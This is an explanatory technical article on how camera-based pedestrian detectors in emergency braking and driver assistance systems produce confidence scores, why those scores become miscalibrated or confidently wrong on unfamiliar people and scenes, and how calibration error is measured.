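# Pedestrian recognition in driver assistance systems and confidence errors on unfamiliar inputs

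## How does a driver assistance system recognise a pedestrian, and what does its confidence score mean?

A driver assistance system warns the driver, or brakes and steers for them, while the driver remains responsible for the driving. To protect pedestrians, it has to find them in images from a forward-facing camera. The main tools for this are deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers by running the network over large collections of images in which annotators have marked the pedestrians. A network that locates objects in an image is called a detector, and it gives each person it reports a confidence score between 0 and 1. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from a German research organisation, describes the score as a measure of how likely the assigned category is to be correct, but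 the score often overstates that likelihood.

The best-known function that depends on such a detector is automatic emergency braking (AEB). In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, describes AEB as a system whose sensors and subsystems detect an imminent crash, apply the brakes if the driver has not, and add force if the driver brakes too weakly. Pedestrian AEB does this when it predicts a collision with a pedestrian. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built for the US in 2022 had some form of AEB. In 2019, 6,272 pedestrians died in US crashes, and about 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when cameras have the least light. NHTSA also cites an estimate that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent.

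### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Carmakers publish little about how their production systems work, so the easiest system to follow step by step is SMIRK, an open-source automatic emergency braking (AEB) system for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it and documented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

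The camera delivers frames of 752 by 480 pixels, and SMIRK has to process at least ten a second. Its detector is YOLOv5s ("You Only Look Once"), a network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. YOLO divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts boxes that might enclose an object, a confidence score for each box, and a class. SMIRK's version has a single class, pedestrian.

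The detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one person, so the next step removes duplicates. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and separate boxes have an IoU of 0. The system usually keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes lower-scoring boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The scores therefore affect which boxes remain, even before the system checks whether a score is high enough to act on. When two people walk close together, this step can also delete the box for one of them.

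The system then discards any detection that scores below a decision threshold, which in SMIRK is 0.448. Borg and colleagues chose this value because it produced about one false detection per thousand images when they ran the detector on 27,843 validation images. The threshold therefore reflects the rate of false alarms they were willing to accept, not a judgement that a 44.8 percent chance of a pedestrian was enough to brake for.

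A single frame is weak evidence, so systems track objects over time. A tracker links boxes in successive frames to one object and estimates how it moves, which lets the system keep following the object when the detector misses it in one frame. One of SMIRK's requirements is that, in 99 percent of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame. Five frames last half a second, during which a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers nearly 10 metres, so waiting for more frames leaves less distance for braking.

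Many cars also carry radar, which measures distance and closing speed directly but is much worse than a camera at telling a person from a signpost. Combining the two is called sensor fusion, and the order varies between designs. SMIRK starts with the radar. It divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes its motion. It sends the latest camera image to the detector only if the result is under 4 seconds. (For a person standing in the road and a car at 70 km/h, 4 seconds is about 78 metres.) After a positive detection, SMIRK checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the object behaves in a way that is physically possible for a pedestrian. If both checks pass, it brakes at full force. Because the radar comes first, the detector never scores a person who gives no usable radar return.

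*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a research prototype with a brake condition short enough to write out. With $r$ the distance to the object and $v_r$ the closing speed, the prototype brakes if and only if

$$d(P) \ge \tau, \qquad 3 \le r \le 25 \text{ m}, \qquad \frac{r}{|v_r|} - 1.0 \text{ s} < 2.5 \text{ s}.$$

Here $d(P)$ is a value computed from a patch $P$ of the camera image, and $\tau$ is its threshold. It has the same role as the confidence score in SMIRK. At a speed of 36 km/h and a distance of 20 metres, the time to collision is 2 seconds and both radar conditions hold, so the car brakes if $d(P)$ is even slightly above $\tau$ and otherwise does not.

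Production systems can usually warn the driver before they brake. Forward collision warning uses the same kind of distance and speed estimate to trigger a light, a sound or a vibration. NHTSA counts it as one component of AEB, along with automatic braking when the driver does not react and extra brake force when the driver brakes too weakly.

### Emergency braking is not Level 2 assistance

The standard vocabulary for automation in cars comes from the engineering body SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its levels run from 0 (no driving automation) through 1 (driver assistance), 2 (partial), 3 (conditional) and 4 (high) to 5 (full driving automation). A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. SAE therefore excludes warnings and AEB, which intervenes only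 for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. The popular chart of the levels, printed in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), accordingly lists AEB as an example under Level 0. Borg and colleagues assign SMIRK to Level 1, which is a mistake under SAE's definitions.

Level 2 features work continuously. According to the chart in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Level 1 features steer or control speed, and Level 2 features do both at the same time, for instance by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control. The driver must supervise constantly and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. SAE defines the levels by these roles, not by how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

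A car can have emergency braking running in the background while a Level 2 feature steers and holds speed. SAE notes that a driving automation system may share hardware and software with other vehicle systems. One detector could therefore supply the same confidence score to both functions, and each could apply its own threshold.

### Missed and phantom detections

A detector can miss a person who is present (a missed detection) or report a person where there is none (a phantom detection). The cause of a phantom detection may be a shadow, or a real traffic cone or animal that the network has labelled as a person.

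Borg and colleagues judged that for SMIRK, missing a pedestrian is a more severe hazard than braking for one who isn't there. A miss carries a high risk of death, but it is also easier to control, because the driver can still brake. Unnecessary braking can also kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver, which is a reasonable assumption for plain emergency braking but less reasonable when a Level 2 feature has been driving for an hour.

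Lowering the confidence threshold makes a detector miss fewer objects but raise more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this trade-off in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a small university study with some stages still only planned. They took YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector that they did not retrain for driving, and looked for thresholds at which it missed no more than 20 percent of objects of all kinds. These thresholds produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image on road images with fog, rain, snow or sand, and between 43 and 117 on a different set of driving images taken at night. A threshold tuned on clear days avoided this many false alarms at night but missed 28 to 36 percent of objects. A detector trained on night driving would presumably do much better, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that one fixed threshold gives very different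 miss rates in different conditions.

Taylor and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing what to keep. Let $p$ be the probability that a box contains a real object, and let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. Dropping the box costs $\lambda p$ on average, and keeping it costs $1-p$. Keeping is the cheaper option when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

Someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box whose probability $p$ of containing a pedestrian is at least 0.1. If a raw score is used in place of a real probability, the 0.1 threshold no longer matches that trade-off between false alarms and misses.

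### What a score of 0.8 means

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 detections scored 0.8 should be correct. Calibration describes groups of detections, because any single box either contains a person or does not. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move from one setting to another, reports that detectors often become miscalibrated when the images change, with scores too high for wrong detections or too low for correct ones.

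Nothing in the arithmetic of a network guarantees calibration in the first place. The last layer of SMIRK's detector uses the sigmoid function,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which squeezes any number $z$ into the range from 0 to 1. A $z$ of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. Now imagine doubling every $z$ in the network's output. The 0.90 becomes 0.99, and SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 would have to move to about 0.397. After that adjustment the detector keeps exactly the same boxes, in the same order of confidence. It finds pedestrians as well as it ever did, yet if its scores matched the true frequencies before the change, they cannot match them after it.

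A number can look like a probability, and even satisfy the axioms of probability, without being calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) makes this point about image classifiers and demonstrates it on a network that scores whether a picture contains a vehicle. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the network's scores were calibrated, with a p-value below 0.0001. Engineers can correct scores after training, but Henne, Gansloser and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that the correction is specific to a particular dataset and stops holding for inputs too different from it.

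Under the common convention, a detection counts as correct only if the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box an annotator drew. Borg and colleagues show a case where SMIRK's detector drew a box around part of a pedestrian, and the detection counted as a false positive because its IoU was only 0.3. Braking would still have been right if that pedestrian had been on a collision course. Scores calibrated at an IoU of 0.5 will also be too high for anyone who needs a tighter fit.

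Confidence scores also don't cover places where the detector reports nothing. As *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) explains, detectors by default output a score for the most likely class but no explicit probability that a spot is background (Faster R-CNN, a two-stage design, is an exception). *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) argues that to plan its path, a vehicle needs a measure of how sure the system is that the road ahead is free. Missed detections have no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, so the usual calibration check leaves them out. If a street has 100 pedestrians and a detector reports ten boxes, each scored 0.8, of which eight are correct, the detector is perfectly calibrated even though it has missed 92 people.

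### Unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar people

Designers limit the conditions in which a system has to work. These conditions, which include roads, speeds, weather and light, are its operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK's ODD covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its detector only has to recognise upright people. Fraunhofer suggests comparable limits for detectors meant for real streets. For example, they might only have to recognise people who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden.

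An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image, or part of one, unlike the data the detector was trained on. Despite the similar abbreviation, this is different from an input outside the ODD. Cones and boxes can appear inside SMIRK's ODD, but Borg and colleagues still treat them as OOD. Heavy snow is outside SMIRK's ODD, but it would not be OOD for a detector trained on many images of it.

An image can be unfamiliar as a whole or only in one region, and *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) bases its definitions on this difference. In a covariate shift, such as fog, every pixel changes but the objects in the scene are still of known kinds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another example, a network trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In a semantic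 shift, the frame as a whole looks ordinary but one part contains something new. It might belong to a class absent from training, such as a kangaroo in front of a detector trained on city streets, a hypothetical example from *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). It might also be a new variant of a known class, such as a person in a bulky carnival costume.

The costumed person fits the formal definitions badly. For the semantic case, Schmidt and colleagues require the object's label to have a probability near zero in the training data. That is true of "kangaroo" but not of "pedestrian", which is one of the most common labels there. Their text also counts new variants of known categories, so the formula presumably assumes finer labels than detectors use. The distinction matters in practice because a check that rejects unfamiliar input correctly rejects the kangaroo, for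 which a pedestrian detector has no correct class, but also rejects the person in costume, who is a real pedestrian.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A middling score can have two quite different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves: sensor noise, motion blur, a figure so distant that it covers a handful of pixels. Collecting more training images does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data, which leaves open which of many possible networks is the right one, and more data of the right sort does reduce it. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names the epistemic kind as the one usually of interest for detecting OOD inputs, and gives the standard way to separate the two:

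$$\underbrace{H[Y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[Y; \theta \mid x, D]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. $x$ is the image, $D$ is the training data, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one of the networks that fit the data. The epistemic term measures how much those networks' predictions differ.

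Suppose engineers train ten networks on the same images and average their scores. If all ten give a blurred shape 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric because the scores don't differ. If five give an odd-looking shape 0.95 and the other five give it 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but only about 0.29 bits are aleatoric. The other 0.71 bits are epistemic, because they come from the difference between the networks' scores. Every score is close to 0 or 1, yet half of the networks are wrong. A car that runs only one network gets either 0.95 or 0.05, and that single score can't show the disagreement.

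The two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart in practice, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes. Fog, for example, blurs a pedestrian and may also be rare in the training set. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports some success at separating them for individual detections in tracking videos. Its two estimates were almost uncorrelated, and the aleatoric estimate rose as bounding boxes fitted worse. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and the largest version of YOLOv8. That drop is questionable evidence that the estimate measures epistemic uncertainty, which is usually attributed to missing data, because a larger network does not add data. A more direct test would be whether the estimate rises for people who look unlike anyone in the training images.

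## How can a detector be confidently wrong about a person in an unfamiliar part of the image?

During training, a detector's network learns a boundary between pedestrians and everything else. The confidence score depends on which side of the boundary an input falls and how far from it. The pedestrians in the training images fill only part of their side. An input unlike any of them can still lie far from the boundary on the pedestrian side and get a high score, because the score doesn't measure how closely the input resembles the training data.

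Detectors with several classes often use the softmax function instead of a separate sigmoid for each class. It turns the raw scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}.$$

A softmax score depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose a detector gives an image patch raw scores of 11 for pedestrian, 7 for cyclist and 7 for car. The softmax score for pedestrian is 0.965. Raw scores of 1, −3 and −3 also give 0.965, although they may mean that the patch matched none of the three classes well. Networks are known to confidently assign a class to images that mean nothing to a human viewer. Bendale and Boult, who designed a network layer for rejecting unknown classes, attribute this fault to networks having to assign every image to one of a fixed set of known classes.

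### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network can come arbitrarily close to full confidence on inputs far from its training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

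The proof starts from some input $x$ and multiplies all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line and crosses from region to region. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one that it has left, and since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in the last one for good. In that region the difference between the raw scores of two classes is

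$$f_1(\alpha x) - f_2(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rows of $V$ for the two classes. The first term grows with $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed, so the softmax score of the leading class approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rows.

With two classes, a raw score difference of 2 gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. If the fixed term is zero, tripling the input within the same region triples the difference to 6 and raises the confidence to 0.998, even though the input looks no more like a pedestrian. If 0.5 of the original difference came from the fixed term, tripling the input gives a difference of 5 and a confidence of 0.993, which is nearly as high. In a detector with a single sigmoid score, the same scaling pushes the score towards 1 or 0, depending on the direction,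 so the detector can confidently report a pedestrian who isn't there or confidently miss one who is.

Dividing all raw scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't solve this, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels the division. But the problem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose output depends on the distance to stored training examples, give every class roughly equal confidence far from the data.

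### Camera images have limits

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. They tested scaling anyway, multiplying random noise by a growing factor until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 8.1. When they forced the results back into the valid range of pixel values, the network's confidence stayed above 95 percent for 99.9 percent of these images. This shows that a network can be overconfident on images with valid pixel values, but road cameras don't produce rescaled noise.

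Their tests with real photographs are more relevant. The same network's confidence averaged 0.949 on new images of its ten classes, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers and 0.738 on pictures of classrooms. The drop was too small to be of much use, since a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the familiar images also accepted 78 percent of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give low confidence on noise. This reduced its average confidence on house numbers to 0.263 but left it at 0.745 on classrooms, whose images are structured more like the training photographs. An unfamiliar pedestrian on an ordinary street is presumably closer to the classroom case, since most of the picture looks normal.

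Other evidence suggests that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with several kinds of change, such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. The easier it was for a small separate model to tell the new data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to one constant answer. That answer is roughly the best guess without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

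Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar images produced smaller values, so the output depended mostly on the fixed numbers that each layer adds. Images deliberately altered to mislead a network were among the exceptions. The results from CIFAR-10 fit the pattern only partly. A blind guess among ten equally common classes has a confidence of 0.1, but the average confidence on house numbers was still 0.800.

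The blind guess is a cautious answer for a classifier but probably not for a pedestrian detector, because most places in a street image contain no pedestrian. If one candidate box in a thousand contained a pedestrian during training, the best blind guess is a score of 0.001. Many training methods raise this score by giving pedestrians extra weight, but it is likely to stay far below a threshold such as SMIRK's 0.448. A detector that drifts towards the blind guess when an unfamiliar person appears would therefore report no pedestrian there. This is an extrapolation from Kang and colleagues' result, because they tested no detectors.

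The theorem is also weakened by newer architectures, many of which include layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in an idealised network of infinite width, a single such layer keeps the output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The raw score difference then can't grow forever, but if it stops growing at 6, the confidence is still 0.998.

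### Training counts unlabelled regions as background

Detectors also learn from mistakes in their labels. Annotators draw boxes around the objects of interest and leave the rest of the image unmarked. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) points out that the standard training method treats every unmarked region as background. If an annotator overlooks a person, the detector is therefore trained on that person as an example of background.

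The usual penalty for a background region with score $p$ is $-\ln(1-p)$. If the detector correctly gives an unmarked person a score of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30, compared with only 0.11 for a score of 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, so it pushes down the score for this person, and probably for others who look similar.

Such gaps are common. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) gives the example of a group of people in which annotators mark only a few. The list of classes can also cause gaps. According to *VOS* (2022), BDD-100k, a widely used set of driving images, has ten labels: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. An annotator labeling a wheelchair user must decide whether "pedestrian" or "rider" fits. If annotators decide differently, or some leave the person out, the detector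 learns from contradictory examples.

A detector can also classify a person as background when the training labels are correct. Background has no typical appearance. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) describes it as a small sample from an infinite set of things that are not targets. The network's response to a shape absent from the training data depends on which training examples the shape resembles. Someone crouching under a dark rain cape may look more like the rubbish bags in the training images than like the pedestrians.

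It's less clear how much harm missing labels do in practice. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) distinguishes the effect of having fewer examples of a class from the effect of training on false examples of background. In a two-stage detector, the first stage proposes regions for the second to classify. Performance hardly changed when the paper left out labels only for training the first stage. The second stage processes far fewer regions, and these include a large fraction of the objects in the image, so missing labels are likely to do more harm there. In *Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video* (2017), using unidentified objects as background examples also caused few errors.

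Those results suggest that occasional missing labels for common objects do little harm, because the many correct labels outweigh the few wrong ones. They are less reassuring about unusual kinds of pedestrian. If the training images contain 10,000 ordinary pedestrians and five wheelchair users, and the annotators left all five unlabeled, average accuracy would barely change.

### Silent misses

When the detector treats a person as background, it reports no box, so later components have no score to check. The network may still compute a low score for that location internally, but it is one of thousands of low scores, nearly all of them correct.

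*DASH* (2025) documents detector failures of this kind with everyday objects. It examined photographs that contained a given object but that a detector had scored below 0.1 for it. Some of the objects were small and hard to see, but the detector also missed clearly visible pots and taps. It also gave low scores to plush mice and coloured eggs, which are unfamiliar versions of familiar classes. These are the closest examples to a pedestrian in a bulky costume, although results for eggs are weak evidence about people. Track tests and audits can show more directly which people and clothing a road detector misses.

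In a two-stage detector, the person can disappear even earlier. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* writes the probability of an output $y$ for an image $x$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid b, x)\,P(b \mid x)\,db,$$

where $b$ is the set of regions that the first stage proposes. If the first stage proposes nothing near a person, the second stage never gets to score them. Suppose the proposals cover only 70 percent of the people in an unfamiliar setting. Even a perfect second stage would then find at most 70 percent, and improving its scores could not change that.

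### A probability that the road is empty

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* tries to provide the number that ordinary detectors lack. Its method is a conditional marked Poisson point process, a model from spatial statistics that treats the centre of each object as a point that appears at random somewhere in the image. A network looks at the image and outputs an intensity $\lambda$ for every pixel, which is high where the centre of an object is likely. Each point also has "marks": the width, height and class of the object's box. Adding up the intensity over a region $A$ gives the expected number of centres there, and the probability that the region contains none is

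$$P(\text{no centre in } A) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\right).$$

If the intensity over a patch of road adds up to 0.05, the patch is free with a probability of 0.951. For a patch twice the size with the same intensity, the probability is 0.905. The part of the training objective that concerns the centres is

$$\int \lambda(\xi)\,d\xi - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \lambda(\xi_i),$$

where $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ are the centres of the $n$ labelled objects. The first term penalises intensity anywhere in the image, and the second rewards it at those centres.

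The main tests used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. The researchers also used images from drones and from a robot's view close to the ground. In each validation image, they drew 50 random boxes of a fixed area and compared the predicted probability that a box was free with how often such boxes were actually free. For 1,000-pixel boxes in Cityscapes, the average gap ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0029 across the three network architectures tested.

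They compared this with networks of the same three architectures that classify each pixel separately. For these networks, the gap was between 0.059 and 0.225. To get a probability for a whole box, the researchers had to multiply the probabilities of its pixels. Even if each of 1,000 pixels has a 0.999 probability of being road, the product is only 0.37, so empty road looks occupied.

The very small gaps are weak evidence that a model can detect people. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels. If it shows 20 objects, a random box of 1,000 pixels contains an object's centre about 1 percent of the time. A model that gave every box a 99 percent probability of being free would therefore have almost no gap, even though it would never detect anyone.

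The results for two conventional detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, support this concern. When the researchers multiplied the detectors' scores as if they were pixel probabilities, the gap was 0.99. A simple correction fitted to boxes of 1,000 pixels reduced it to 0.0023, about as good as the point process. The better argument for the point process is its consistency across box sizes, since it kept its gap below 0.02 from 250 to 10,000 pixels, while the correction failed at sizes other than 1,000.

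The test also counts a box as free when it contains part of a person but not the centre of their bounding box. A stricter test, which allows no overlap with any object's box, is closer to what a car needs. Under that test, the gap rose to between 0.074 and 0.105 for boxes of 1,000 pixels. The method is also somewhat less accurate at detecting objects. The method's three versions scored between 49 and 55 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, against 59 for Faster R-CNN and 57 for CenterNet.

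All the study's test images came from the same datasets as its training images, so the results do not show whether the network's confidence is reliable for unfamiliar people. The training objective still counts an unlabelled person as empty space, so the network can learn the same mistake as an ordinary detector and report a high probability that the road is free. The researchers describe the uncertainty their model captures as aleatoric and suggest adding a method for epistemic uncertainty. Averaging five separately trained networks raised accuracy from about 51 to 54, but the gap on the stricter test stayed at about 0.10.

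### Shortcuts from context

Training rewards any cue that separates labelled people from background, even if the cue is not part of the person. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* lists changes in context among the causes of detector failure, since how an object relates to its surroundings can differ between places. Pavements and upright posture are plausible shortcuts for detecting pedestrians. If nearly everyone in the training images is standing or walking beside a road, a network can reduce its errors by relying on both.

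As an invented example, suppose a detector's raw score starts at −1.5 and gains 1.0 for a human outline, 1.5 for an upright shape and 1.0 for a pavement nearby. A person standing on the pavement gets a raw score of 2.0 and a confidence of 0.88. A person crouching in the middle of the road gets only the 1.0 for their outline, which leaves a raw score of −0.5 and a confidence of 0.38. SMIRK's threshold would discard that detection. A post beside the pavement has no human outline but gets a raw score of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.73, so the system would report it as a pedestrian. A real network doesn't have a simple list of cues like this, but in principle one shortcut can cause it both to miss people and to report objects as pedestrians.

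Shortcuts can also affect how a car responds to a person it has recognised. In the driving simulator CARLA, pedestrians appear only when they matter to a scenario, so a driving model trained there may learn to react strongly whenever it sees one. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for complete driving models, tests this by placing a crowd on the pavement. In another scenario, a pedestrian crosses while the car is passing a construction site. The training scenarios never show a car stopping during that manoeuvre.

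### Four outcomes

A detector can miss an unfamiliar person, misclassify them, put the box in the wrong place, or report an object as a person. The confidence score can't reveal a miss, so evidence of one has to come from another source, such as an earlier frame, the radar, or a runtime monitor that checks for unfamiliar input.

A detector that assigns the wrong class still outputs a box, often with a high score, though the score may be low if two classes compete. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) shows a detector trained without zebras confidently labelling one as a horse. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020) found that detectors reported unknown objects as known ones, often with very high confidence, even though they had been trained to reject everything outside their classes. A driving detector might report someone on a mobility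 scooter as a motorcycle with a score of 0.9. SMIRK's detector can't make this error because it has only one class, so it would either find the person or miss them.

A misplaced box can have a high score too, because the score mainly concerns the class. Henne and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about the position, and describe networks that estimate the second separately. For each box coordinate, such a network outputs a predicted position $f$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. With $y$ as the true position, the training penalty is

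$$\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2.$$

For an error of 10 pixels, the penalty is 13.2 if the network gives a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2, and 2.8 if it gives 10. Training therefore favors a large $\sigma$ where large errors are common, but only on the training images, so the network can still place a box badly around a person in an unfamiliar posture and give it a small $\sigma$.

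When a detector mistakes an object for a person, its score applies to that mistake, so a low score is a useful warning. But the score can also be high. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) warns that detectors may miss objects from outside their training classes, such as a dead animal on the road, or report them as known objects with too much confidence. Printed pictures of people may also be mistaken for real people, and *Fail2Drive* includes one of a walking child on an advertisement or bus stop. Raising the decision threshold doesn't solve this, because if a rubbish bin and a person in an unusual costume both score 0.5, any threshold that discards the bin also discards the person.

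## How is a confidence error measured, and can it be corrected?

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, testers run a detector on labelled images and sort its detections into bins by confidence score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of detections that are correct. ECE is the average gap, with more weight for bins that hold more detections:

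$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of detections in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of detections, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of detections in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average score of all detections in the bin.

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians. It gives 400 of these detections a score of 0.9, and 75 percent of them are correct. Another 300 score 0.6, with 55 percent correct, and the last 300 score 0.3, with 35 percent correct. The ECE is then

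$$0.4 \times |0.75 - 0.9| + 0.3 \times |0.55 - 0.6| + 0.3 \times |0.35 - 0.3| = 0.09.$$

The scores are off by 9 percentage points on average, but by 15 points for the detections that a car is most likely to brake for. Expected calibration error (ECE) also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, so scores of 0.6 that are 5 points too high count as much as scores of 0.3 that are 5 points too low.

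### Missed pedestrians don't enter the sum

$N$ is the number of detections, so pedestrians the detector misses don't affect the ECE. In the example, 570 of the 1,000 detections are correct. The ECE is 0.09 whether the images contain 600 pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 30, or 2,000, of whom it missed 1,430.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images from clear days and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset. One detector, YOLO11m, had a better ECE at night (0.014) than on clear days (0.021), but the share of people it found fell from 55 to 36 percent. About three quarters of its person detections were correct in both conditions, so its main failure at night was missing people, which ECE doesn't measure.

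Faster R-CNN had a far worse ECE of 0.256 at night but found 39 percent of the people. It also produced many more false alarms, with only 31 percent of its person detections correct. Choosing between the two detectors by ECE alone would favor the one that found fewer people. The ECE figures also pool people with cars, buses and trucks, and the night images contain more than twice as many cars as people, so the calibration error for pedestrians may be larger than these figures suggest.

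ECE depends heavily on which detections the testers include. Adding 9,000 boxes scored 0.01 to the example, of which 1 percent are correct, lowers the ECE from 0.09 to 0.009, although no score for a likely pedestrian has changed. Discarding all boxes scored below SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 instead raises the ECE from 0.09 to 0.107.

One of the main criticisms of the field in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) concerns test protocols. As Taylor and colleagues summarise it, common protocols measured accuracy on one set of detections and calibration on another. A detector could therefore get a good accuracy figure with its low-scoring boxes included and a good calibration figure with them left out, even when no single threshold would give both. Kuzucu's group measured accuracy and calibration on the detections that remain after thresholding, because a deployed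 system would use those.

### Box overlap, position and size

To count as correct, a detection needs an accurate enough box as well as the right class. For the box, Mahin and colleagues use the usual IoU cut-off of 0.5. Three measures from 2020 to 2024 address the complications this causes.

In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), Küppers and colleagues proposed the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which sorts detections into bins by box position and size as well as by score. Suppose 200 detections score 0.8. Half are large boxes of nearby people, and 95 percent of these are correct. The other half are small boxes of distant people, and 65 percent are correct. Overall, 80 percent are correct, so the ordinary ECE is zero. With separate bins for large and small boxes, the D-ECE is 0.15.

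D-ECE is difficult to use because it needs so many bins. Ten bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 100,000 combinations. The night images in Mahin and colleagues' test contain 829 people, so nearly all of those combinations would be empty. Testers have to use a few coarse bins instead, which can hide the variation that D-ECE is meant to find.

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania introduced the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors* (2023). It compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct detections multiplied by their average IoU. If 80 percent of the detections scored 0.8 are correct and their average IoU is 0.75, the target is 0.6, so the score is 0.2 too high. Kuzucu's group removed the IoU cut-off of 0.5 and compared the score directly with the average IoU. The partial box that SMIRK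 drew around a pedestrian, with an IoU of 0.3, then counts as 0.3 instead of as an error.

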